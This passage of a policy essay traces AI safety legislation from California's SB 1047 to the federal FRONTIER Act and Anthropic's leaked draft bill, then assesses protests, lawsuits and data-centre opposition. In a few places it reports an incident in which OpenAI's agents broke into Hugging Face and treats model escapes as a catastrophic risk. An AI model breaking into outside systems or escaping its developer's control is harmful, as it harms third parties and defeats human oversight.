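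In July Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener changed it. In a letter quoted in the LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*, the company proposed "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement". Companies would choose their own precautions, and the state would hold them responsible if their models caused a catastrophe. Anthropic also wanted to remove the new agency and narrow the protection for whistleblowers. One reader replied that broad protection had risks, but that a company pressing on despite an employee's concerns was much riskier.

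Anthropic reasonably argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best, so a detailed rulebook might have required the wrong ones. But penalties after the fact only weakly deter the worst outcomes, because no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it is worth.

Wiener accepted many of the amendments in August. He removed the agency and limited the attorney general to suing for damages after a harm or when one was imminent. The audits, safety plans and shutdown requirement stayed. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though the company wasn't certain. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill. Both chambers passed it, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

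Amodei gave his own account in early December 2026, in a public reply to Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated the full reply in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). Amodei had concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was neutral, and Anthropic, with about 500 employees, did not yet count as large. He spent hours a day for several weeks drafting alternative versions of the bill and trying to soften other companies' opposition. The other companies decided the amended bill was still too strict, and Anthropic would not weaken it further.

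He also blames safety advocates. He thinks they pushed a bill that was too strong, turned it into a fight between camps on social media, and so helped create the anti-regulation coalition that shaped the next two years.

The veto is consistent with what Amodei says about the governor. His complaint about the advocates is harder to accept, because the companies fought the weaker version too. The amendments didn't win over any of them, though they should have won over at least one. Wiener gave up enforcement before harm occurred and got a cautious letter from the one company that was already sympathetic.

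### What the states passed instead

Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a new bill, SB 53. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. This is the California law that protects some whistleblowers at AI companies. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. It has no shutdown requirement and creates no new liability for catastrophes. Wiener also removed a requirement for independent audits shortly before the final vote.

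Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53*, it wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Such a company can therefore obey the law without changing its practices, but it now risks a fine of up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework. It can still rewrite the framework, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. Two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

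Amodei rejects the charge that Anthropic backed a watered-down law. He says the company had drafted a stronger version, which contributed to the bill, and that Wiener had to compromise so that at least one other large company would stay neutral.

New York's legislature passed a tougher bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained that the bill's key definitions were too broad and unclear for companies to know how to comply. Some safety advocates thought he had misrepresented the bill, and one told Anthropic's staff they should stop making its models more capable.

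Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act that December, after legislators agreed to rewrite most of it along the lines of California's law. The rewrite removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. It kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, shorter than California's, and added an office to oversee the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version.

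Both legislatures had passed strong bills over the companies' objections, but the governors stopped them. This supports Amodei's view that a bill needed some company's consent, but that consent mattered only because the two governors wanted it. A campaigner with more influence over either governor might have needed less help from the companies.

Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which includes the independent audits that California had dropped. Amodei calls it the strongest AI law in the country and says that Anthropic played a key part in passing it. He also says that SB 53 opened the way for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. In experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, voluntary programmes dissuaded people from seeking stricter laws, but a weak law does not seem to have deterred legislators in Illinois. That is a reason to accept the law on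 offer, provided that it leaves other legislatures free to pass a better one.

### Gains that disappeared

Safety advocates inside government had their best year in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, notes that OpenAI was then openly calling for licences for powerful models. That October, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The government's testing institute survived, but under a new name and with less emphasis on safety.

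A less well-known loss that month was the Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022 to investigate major hacking incidents. It had produced a frank report on a break-in at Microsoft. A departmental memo dissolved the board in the middle of its next investigation, according to *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026) by Daniel Parshall, who runs the Canary Institute for AI Policy. Because no law had created the board, the department could end it without one. Parshall contrasts it with the board that investigates air crashes, which has lasted about sixty years because Congress put its duties and funding into law.

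Even a law's rules can be delayed after it passes. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, and its rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to take effect in August 2026. After companies and several governments complained about the burden, the EU postponed most of these rules until December 2027. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in 2025. A 16-month delay is a much smaller setback than the loss of Biden's order, which is why many advocates in Washington were willing to make large concessions for an act of Congress.

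### Safety rules in exchange for preemption

In return, the industry asked for federal preemption. In July 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The moratorium offered safety advocates nothing in exchange. Dean Ball, who had recently left a job as an AI adviser in the Trump White House, then proposed a trade in which Congress would override a range of state AI laws and make the main requirements of SB 53 national law.

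In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, urged the safety movement to negotiate. He expected AI to become a much bigger political issue and thought this would hurt the people who worry about catastrophes. Voters would care about jobs and children, and politicians would respond with laws that did nothing about the most capable models. Safety groups could join the larger coalition, but if the industry wanted one clause removed from a bill that was close to passing, theirs would be the easiest to give up. Leicht also thought the industry's bargaining power was about to shrink, so both sides had a reason to settle early.

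Leicht wanted more in return for preemption than Ball had offered. He argued that national rules copied from California would not justify the risk, and asked for something like light testing before release. If the deal included that, the preemption could cover more than frontier safety. He advised the two sides to start in private, because being seen negotiating would hurt a group's relations with its allies if the talks failed.

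Matthew Myers's secret meeting with the tobacco companies in 1997 shows the weakness of Leicht's plan to trade away state AI laws. Some of those laws mattered mostly to unions and child-safety groups, and safety researchers had no authority to give them up. Leicht expected that Congress could calm such groups with separate laws.

The other main objection was that the trade gave away more than it gained. The sum is simple:

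*gain = harm prevented by the federal law − harm prevented by the state laws it overrides, now and later*

Suppose a federal law would prevent 30 units of harm. Existing state laws prevent 10, and the states would otherwise pass new laws that prevent another 30. If the federal law preempts all of these state laws, the trade does 10 units of net harm. If narrower preemption blocks the existing laws but only 10 units' worth of the new ones, the trade does 10 units of net good.

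Leicht and his critics disagreed mostly about what those future state laws would do. If the laws would have dealt only with chatbots and layoffs, someone who mainly fears losing control of AI would lose little by giving them up. But if states were going to keep tightening their rules on frontier models, as Illinois soon did, Ball's offer would have fixed the national standard at the level of California's compromise.

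### The money behind the bargaining

Leicht's case rested partly on the industry's spending. Leading the Future, the pro-AI network funded by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, started in August 2025 with $100 million in promised funds. Leicht put the total at $200 million, including a similar effort by Meta. He imagined the network's staff phoning congressional offices, mentioning the money, and warning members to avoid a list of safety groups. Such a threat can influence members even if the money is never spent, since most would rather not test whether it is serious.

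Leading the Future made Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in New York's assembly, its first target when he ran for Congress. Other legislators could see that sponsoring such a bill might make them targets too.

Anthropic's $20 million for Public First Action was a fifth of what Leading the Future started with. Amodei's reply to Bullock counts this funding among Anthropic's contributions to AI safety, along with its work against several attempts at federal preemption. Leicht doubted that safety money could offset the threat, because it could not protect every legislator the industry might attack. He also thought that money buys less when voters care about the issue, and that the cryptocurrency industry won easily because hardly anyone voted on its issue.

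The threat did not stop Illinois or the members of Congress who sponsored frontier AI bills in 2026. But safety groups that rely on Anthropic's money to fight OpenAI's allies would find it awkward to campaign against a bill that Anthropic had written.

### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It proposed a version of the trade Leicht had wanted. Large developers would publish safety frameworks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. In return, the act would preempt some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the preemption covered laws that "specifically regulate"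 the development of AI models.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, explained the possible effects of those two words. No existing preemption law used the phrase, and courts had usually read similar ones by looking at what a state law did in practice. When California banned the sale of meat from inhumanely treated pigs, for example, the Supreme Court treated the ban as an order to slaughterhouses, which only Congress could regulate. By the same logic, a chatbot law that companies could obey only by changing how they train a model might count as a rule about development. Bullock thought Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material would almost certainly be preempted.

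He was more worried about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. He called the draft's safety rules by far the best proposed for the whole country, but judged that the bill as written would do more harm than good. He also criticised people who rejected it without considering it, because without a law the executive branch would deal with dangerous models case by case.

According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), groups representing industry, civil society and labour all opposed the draft. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, quoted by ArcaMax, wanted a national standard that would "protect at least as much as it preempts".

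Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would override state laws only on transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The deadline for reporting an incident fell from 15 days to 72 hours. Companies would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if it hurt nobody. The largest developers, about five companies, would need a licensed evaluator to assess them continually.

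The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model, including one used only inside a company, after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. Each violation could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

Parshall found some losses too. The new bill left out the June draft's industry-wide protections for whistleblowers. Congress provided no money for the new office and gave it no power to demand documents. If a court struck down the federal duties, the preemption would remain, so the states could not fill the gap.

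Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", in *What They’re Saying*, a release from Lori Trahan's office. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought it meaningfully better than the draft. Trahan's office credited the narrower preemption to seven weeks of comments, and the bill did change where critics like Bullock had asked. These critics could tell undecided members whether the bill deserved support, though they had no votes or money to offer.

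OpenAI's agents had meanwhile broken into Hugging Face. Parshall reported that the sponsors' statements mentioned the news, and that the shutdown power was the largest addition to the bill. The break-in may have helped the bill more than any negotiator did. It also counts against Leicht's prediction that warning shots would not be enough to help frontier safety. Leicht himself praised the July bill and said it was worth pursuing.

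Better terms did not produce a law. As of mid-September, the House had yet to vote on any of the eleven AI bills that had cleared committee that summer, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer, But None Has Reached* (Saxena, 2026).

### The bill that Anthropic wrote

In June, Anthropic told Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, as Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations till federal*. It published a framework for such a law the same month. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that Congress was then negotiating a different trade, preemption of state rules in exchange for online safety rules, much as Leicht had feared. Anthropic turned its framework into a draft bill and shared it privately with a few congressional offices.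 Politico published the draft on 16 October.

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court order to block a model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). No other agency could suspend a model.

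Independent evaluators would check each company and warn the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. The company could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. They would have to register with the department but not need a licence.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws overridden | Those that "specifically regulate" model development | Frontier AI laws on transparency, audits and incident reports | Much the same, plus state orders to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
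| Who could stop a model | Nobody new | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks |
| Who checks the largest companies | Independent auditors | Auditors and licensed evaluators | Evaluators who certify themselves |

The fiercest criticism came from people Anthropic might have expected to support it. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the editor of Transformer argued that the draft could make it harder than it already was to stop a dangerous model. A court would have to weigh the harm that a blocking order might do to the company and its users, but Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that nothing required the court to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Bullock predicted that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest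 possible price point".

Hashim also objected that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counted as a safe model. With the state laws gone, only another act of Congress could tighten the rules. The tobacco law of 2009 was broadly worded, which left more room to tighten rules without a new act.

Some of the complaints also apply to the FRONTIER Act. Its emergency power has the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, the bill stops other federal officials from restricting a model over catastrophic risk, and companies would hire their own evaluators. Hashim granted that Anthropic's draft had better provisions on security, models that escape and automated AI research. The FRONTIER Act's real advantages are its licences and the commerce secretary's power to act before going to court.

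Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's dealings with the federal government, answered within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his response at length. Cimino said that the thresholds came straight from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them. He defended the court's role, arguing that the power to halt a model was large enough to need protection against abuse. He promised to revise the section on preemption so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model. He also warned that some members of Congress would not vote for any AI law unless it limited regulation somewhere.

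Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, was not satisfied. He argued that a mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so officials should take a model down first and argue about it in court afterwards. He granted that officials might abuse this power but thought that Anthropic was putting its business first. Hashim was a little more generous. He saw it as the work of a company that wanted protection from a capricious government that had already singled it out. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, so its fear was reasonable, but the same protection would have covered every other developer.

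A weak bill does more damage coming from a company known for caution than from an opponent of regulation, because legislators can treat it as the most that safety advocates expect, and other companies can bargain down from there. Anthropic offered such a bill after the summer's incidents had made stronger terms possible.

### Preemption as a minimum standard

By early December the terms had changed again, and Transformer reported that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would no longer override stronger state laws. The bill had started as an exchange, but most of what it offered the industry was now gone. It still set no binding safety standards of its own.

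Since July, Jacob Coxon's resignation had alarmed Congress, states had been preparing tougher laws, and the reaction to Anthropic's draft had shown that safety groups would attack broad preemption even when a friendly company proposed it. It's hard to tell how much each of these contributed, but none was a concession won in a deal with an AI company. Anyone who had accepted Ball's offer in 2025 would have given up the state laws for much less, though this is partly hindsight, since nobody then could have counted on the Hugging Face break-in. And if Cimino is right about the votes, the better bill may be less likely to pass.

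Amodei's position had changed too. In his second essay on pacing, he had called for internal risk assessments, compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with employee-like access, and a power to delay or block unsafe models, on top of his proposed waiting period. He promised to support all five measures in his reply to Bullock, who had questioned whether Anthropic's lobbying matched its public positions. He also said federal rules should mainly be a floor that states could build on, whereas Anthropic's October draft would have overridden state laws on several of these subjects.

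He took responsibility for two mistakes in that draft. His staff should not have presented the ideas as what looked like a complete bill, and the preemption was too broad. He had not read the draft himself, and he offered this as a sign that Anthropic was not seriously trying to pass it, since he had read SB 1047 very carefully. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some congressional offices had asked for the text. Those offices had no reason to doubt that it was serious.

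Amodei says that Anthropic has argued for the same things in private as in public. This is partly true of the October draft, because the draft followed the framework Anthropic had published in June, and critics could have attacked much of it then. The claim is less convincing on preemption, since by his own account the private text went too far. Bullock and Calvin could correct that text only because somebody leaked it.

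He also defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency that can block any model at will may never develop a rigorous procedure, and may approve more models than an agency that has to justify each decision to a judge. This could be right for routine approvals, but the FDA's defeats in court over tobacco are evidence against it, since an agency that expects to lose may not try to act. The FRONTIER Act would combine a temporary order with a quick hearing, which would give officials a reason to be careful without making them wait for a judge during an emergency.

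Amodei now plans to lobby in person at both state and federal level. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his latest proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic. Terry also wrote that it would soon be clear whether Anthropic supports what it says it supports. Amodei could show that it does by endorsing the revised FRONTIER Act, which leaves stronger state laws alone, or by publishing the changes he wants so that people outside the negotiations can read them.

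## What has outside opposition to AI companies achieved?

Critics such as Bullock and Calvin influenced bills by pointing out faults in the text. Most opponents of AI companies instead collect signatures, protest outside offices, sue, or try to keep data centres out of their towns. These efforts have often drawn attention, but only some have changed what a company does or what a government lets it do.

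### Letters, marches and hunger strikes

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). The letter started a long public argument about regulation, but no company paused. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

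In October 2025 the institute went further with its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry, but the leading companies kept developing AI.

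Within a year of the statement, in September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason magazine objected to the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), which also reported that by November Casar's priority was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Congress has passed neither. The statement may have encouraged the sponsors, but the Hugging Face break-in, which happened between the statement and the bill, probably encouraged them more.

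The protest groups are small. Stop AI wants the US government to shut down OpenAI, close every other company building human-level AI and ban the technology permanently, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI (AI Protest Actions #1)*. PauseAI, which wants an international pause, drew about 300 people to its largest protest so far, in London in February 2026. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that the marchers its reporter asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, that week's biggest AI story, hadn't been following it. The article took this as an encouraging sign that the protest had reached people outside the usual circle.

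Campaigners have done better with politicians than with companies. PauseAI organised the 2025 letter in which sixty British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the promises it made at the Seoul AI summit. A three-person team at ControlAI persuaded more than a hundred members of the British parliament to publicly back AI safety measures. But Google didn't admit to breaking its promises, and Britain still has no AI bill.

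Hunger strikers pressed the companies directly. Guido Reichstadter spent 30 days outside Anthropic's office in 2025 demanding that it stop developing human-level AI, with no reported reply from the company. Michael Trazzi, outside Google DeepMind, asked only that its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, say the company would stop if the others did. In January 2026 Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. Nobody has shown that the strike prompted this answer, and it does not commit Google DeepMind to anything while its competitors continue.

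### Stopping buildings

Opponents of data centres have achieved more. In early 2024 residents of Peculiar, Missouri, learned that a developer planned a $1.5 billion data centre in their town. Their elected representatives had signed confidentiality agreements and couldn't tell them the details. A woman in Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar project, sent the residents her campaign materials. That October the town's board removed data centres from its list of permitted land uses, which ended the project.

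*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 forum post by a technology founder, reports that more than 800 community groups in 49 states were organising against data centres, over twice as many as at the start of the year. It also reports that local opposition stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025, and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. These totals combine delays with cancellations, so companies probably lost much less computing power for good than the totals suggest.

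Opposition has also changed the terms on which companies build data centres. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay electricity rates high enough to cover its data centres' costs and to stop asking towns for property tax reductions. Residents had complained about bills, water and noise, and Microsoft could address some of these complaints without changing its AI.

For people who fear loss of control, this is a weak success. ControlAI opposes a national ban on new data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for the group, Leahy and Alfour expect that companies would build abroad or spend the money on getting more out of the computers they have. Training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, may have cost about $43,000, and training an equivalent model now costs about $73. Leahy and Alfour also think the United States would weaken itself for nothing if China didn't do the same.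 They want an international ban on superintelligence that takes effect only once enough countries have joined.

Their argument is convincing against relying on a ban alone to stop superintelligence. But a shortage of computing power could still slow companies down, and the threat of one gives residents leverage that no march has provided. So far, residents have mostly used that leverage to protect their towns.

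### The vote on the moratorium

Outside opponents won their clearest national victory in July 2025, when the Senate removed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The House had already passed the moratorium, and Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, had tied it to federal broadband funding.

The opposition was unusually broad. State attorneys general and governors wanted to keep their powers, child-safety groups wanted to protect laws about chatbots and social media, and musicians in Tennessee wanted to keep a state law against AI imitations of their voices. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first agreed to a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted some of these laws. Child-safety groups and Bannon's allies attacked the compromise, and she abandoned it the next day. The Senate then voted 99 to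 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin was larger than the actual opposition, because even Cruz voted for removal once he had lost.

AI safety groups can't claim much of the credit. Leicht's *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* attributes the result to genuine popular feeling, which Bannon and Blackburn conveyed to other senators, and says PauseAI's contribution "paled dramatically" beside Bannon's. Still, the vote left California, New York and Illinois free to pass the frontier AI laws they have now. It is also a rare case in which campaigners turned down a compromise and got something better almost at once. But state AI laws remained under threat, and that December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

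### Going to court

Unlike a petition, a lawsuit requires a company to respond. Authors who sued Anthropic showed that it had downloaded about seven million pirated books. In June 2025 a judge ruled that training models on lawfully purchased books was legal but that using the pirated copies was not. Anthropic can therefore still train models on books, but it has to obtain them legally. It settled for at least $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, and agreed to destroy the pirated files.

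Families who sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters, got a change more directly related to safety. The mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued in October 2024, and other families followed. A year later, the company announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18. No court had decided any of the cases by then, but Texas was investigating and the press was paying close attention.

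On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over loss of control. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* reports that the state considers the attack on Hugging Face a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. No court has ruled on that claim. If the case goes ahead, the state's lawyers can demand internal documents, including any evidence that executives dismissed warnings, whereas METR needed OpenAI's consent to investigate the same events.

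### Forty-three disputes compared

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of whoever built, used or governed an AI system. It drew the cases from an incident database, earlier research and news reports, then traced who had complained, what the other side did and how each dispute ended.

The study sorts the outcomes of 43 disputes into four levels. At the lowest, nothing changed or the response was only symbolic. At the other three, individuals got compensation or had a decision reversed, the system was repaired or withdrawn, or an institution changed its policies or a legislature its laws. One dispute could have outcomes at several levels. In 16 disputes, the system or project was abandoned. Six ended with little or nothing, including the 2023 pause letter and Reichstadter's hunger strike.

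These numbers are not odds of success, because Pi and colleagues chose well-documented disputes and most of the targets weren't frontier AI companies. Many were government agencies. Their account of how the targets resisted is more useful:

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada said its chatbot was "a separate legal entity" |
| Deny or play down the harm | An eating disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot |
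| Restrict who can object, and how | Google's Israeli contract bars it from withdrawing services |
| Defend the system | Boris Johnson called an exam-grading algorithm "robust" |
| Keep the details secret | Confidentiality agreements silenced officials in Peculiar |
| Concede a little, or delay | Amazon kept monitoring French warehouse staff while it appealed a fine |

Opponents won fastest when the harm was obvious, somebody was clearly to blame and the institution had an easy alternative. In 2020 the British exam regulator's algorithm lowered nearly 40% of school-leavers' grades. Students protested, and within days the government went back to teachers' assessments. The pause letter had none of these advantages, since it warned of harm that hadn't happened yet and asked companies to pause work central to their business.

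Even a win can take years to enforce. Idaho promised in 2017 to replace a formula that had cut disabled people's care budgets. In 2025 a court held the state in contempt because it still hadn't finished. Pi and colleagues suggest that campaigners first seek evidence and procedural safeguards when a demand threatens an institution's core interests and the harm lies in the future. For AI, that would mean asking for incident reports and audits before asking for a shutdown. Negotiators in state legislatures did roughly this.

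### Do radicals help negotiators?

Baron's model of campaigning predicts that a firm that fears a confrontational group will concede more to a cooperative one. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested the related idea that radicals make the public like moderates more. In two online experiments, 2,772 participants read about one campaign group, whose demands and methods the researchers varied separately, and then about a second, moderate group that was the same for everyone.

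In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. Its members either marched peacefully or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. People who read about the stone-throwing liked that group less, but they rated their support for the moderate group at 73 out of 100, compared with 69 among people who read about the marches. They were also more willing to act for the moderates, at 53 compared with 49. An experiment on animal rights found a similarly small effect. In both experiments, extreme methods increased support for the moderates, but extreme demands made no clear difference.

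This fits poorly with the theory that PauseAI makes other safety groups look reasonable, because PauseAI's demand is radical but its methods are lawful and mild. The experiments were also set up in a way that favoured a positive result, since people read about the moderates straight after the radicals. Simpson and colleagues warn that the effect could shrink or reverse if opponents convince the public that the two groups are the same.

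Other evidence is mixed. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two smaller experiments. Radicals increased support for moderates in a British dispute over university catering, but in an American campaign against fracking the only effect was that the radicals lost support. In six experiments described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, extreme protest made people identify less with the cause.

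A British example suggests how the effect might influence policy. In 2021 a group called Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. Most of the public disliked the blockades, and the group said it had failed. But Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the blockades drew much more attention to insulation, and that moderate groups then won real policy changes. Gas prices also soared over the following year, which would have made insulation popular anyway.

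None of these studies measured what companies or officials conceded in negotiations. For AI, the best evidence on that is still testimony from insiders such as CeSIA's co-founder, who found officials easier to reach after press coverage.

### What frightens people and what moves them

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that headlines about catastrophic AI risks did not consistently reduce people's concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. This is evidence against the claim, made by some critics of the AI safety movement, that talk of extinction distracts the public from present harms. In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read five news headlines about catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, or read none. The catastrophic headlines raised people's estimate of AI's ability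 to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Whatever they had read, participants worried more about the present harms than about extinction.

Campaigners who warn of extinction probably don't harm other causes, but they may not recruit many people. In a March 2026 trial, Social Change Lab measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different harms from AI. On an index that set environmental harm at 100, job losses scored 58 and human extinction 14. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) likewise recommends that campaigners talk about everyday harms.

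It's less clear that people who join because of everyday harms will later support rules for frontier models. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* points to the death of Molly Russell, a British teenager who had seen harmful material on Instagram. Her father's campaign was about children and social media, but it helped produce the Online Safety Act, a broad law that the government has since extended to AI chatbots. This is a good precedent for regulating AI products, but it doesn't show that Parliament would limit how companies train models that no customer has used.

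Social Change Lab's *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) found that the movement is small, concentrated in rich countries and split between people who focus on present harms and people who focus on extinction. Civic groups working on AI safety received less than 0.1% of the world's AI funding. The report recommends more coordination and more money for local organising.

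In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025), the same organisation listed five things a movement needs: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunity. It judged that the AI safety movement had not yet had a triggering event or found such a leader. The Hugging Face break-in and Jacob Coxon's resignation have since come close to providing both, but there is little sign so far that the protest groups have grown to match.

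### Would a mass movement make things worse?

Leicht thinks the movement would be a bigger problem if it succeeded. Useful AI policies change as the technology does, and a movement formed in 2023 to stop AI development at the level of GPT-4 would have an unworkable demand today. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and adjust their demands accordingly, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht therefore expects people with simpler grievances, such as hostility to technology companies, to take over the movement. He prefers narrow groups like Encode, which began as a youth organisation and has worked on laws against AI-generated child abuse material.

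Rogers replied in Transformer that many experts underestimate the public's ability to understand complex subjects. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* adds that safety groups have hardly tried to engage the public. Others propose that the public make the issue impossible to ignore while experts write the rules. The moratorium vote suggests that public pressure can work when the goal is to block a bad law. Governors, musicians and parents opposed the moratorium for different reasons, but they only had to agree to reject it. Designing a good law would be much harder for such a coalition, so Leicht's worry applies more to campaigns for new rules.

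He also fears that paid organising will make genuine concern look fake. He thinks senators took the opposition to the moratorium seriously because it didn't seem manufactured. The Philadelphia Inquirer has since described an eight-week fellowship that required online creators to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. Groups can reduce suspicion by disclosing who pays them, and politicians can check a campaign's claims against independent polls. In one such poll from October 2025, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development.

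Polarisation worries the protesters too. Felix de Simone of PauseAI's American branch says climate change became a partisan issue in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". PauseAI tries to appeal to both parties, and the moratorium's opponents did include both. Bipartisan appeal is harder to achieve for the ban on superintelligence, because both its sponsors are on the left. Without Republican sponsors, the ban could look like a left-wing cause, even though Bannon also supports banning superintelligence.

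Threats of violence could do faster damage. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat by an activist who was reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence, and PauseAI forbids its members to break the law. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* reports that another organisation quickly parted ways with a campaigner who had once said that the "proper reaction" to AI risks was to burn down AI labs. The radical flank experiments do not justify such methods. People could get hurt, and any gain for moderates was small and depended on the public telling the groups apart, which is difficult in a movement this small.

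The remaining objection is that pressure will let less careful companies take the lead. Protesters often target Anthropic, which has promised more than most of its competitors. Reichstadter sat outside its office, and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes another rally there in March 2026. Campaigners can answer that they want rules for every company, as ControlAI does, and that a lawsuit or state law can reach careless companies that would ignore a hunger strike. No campaign has yet slowed one frontier company enough to show whether another would take its place. The risk is greater when a campaign succeeds against a single company than when it seeks laws.

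### Pressure on the critics

Companies have also made opposition harder. In 2025, while defending itself against Musk's lawsuit to stop its restructuring, OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for documents, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. In August a sheriff's deputy went to the home of Nathan Calvin of Encode to deliver a subpoena for his private messages about SB 53, a California bill that Encode was supporting.

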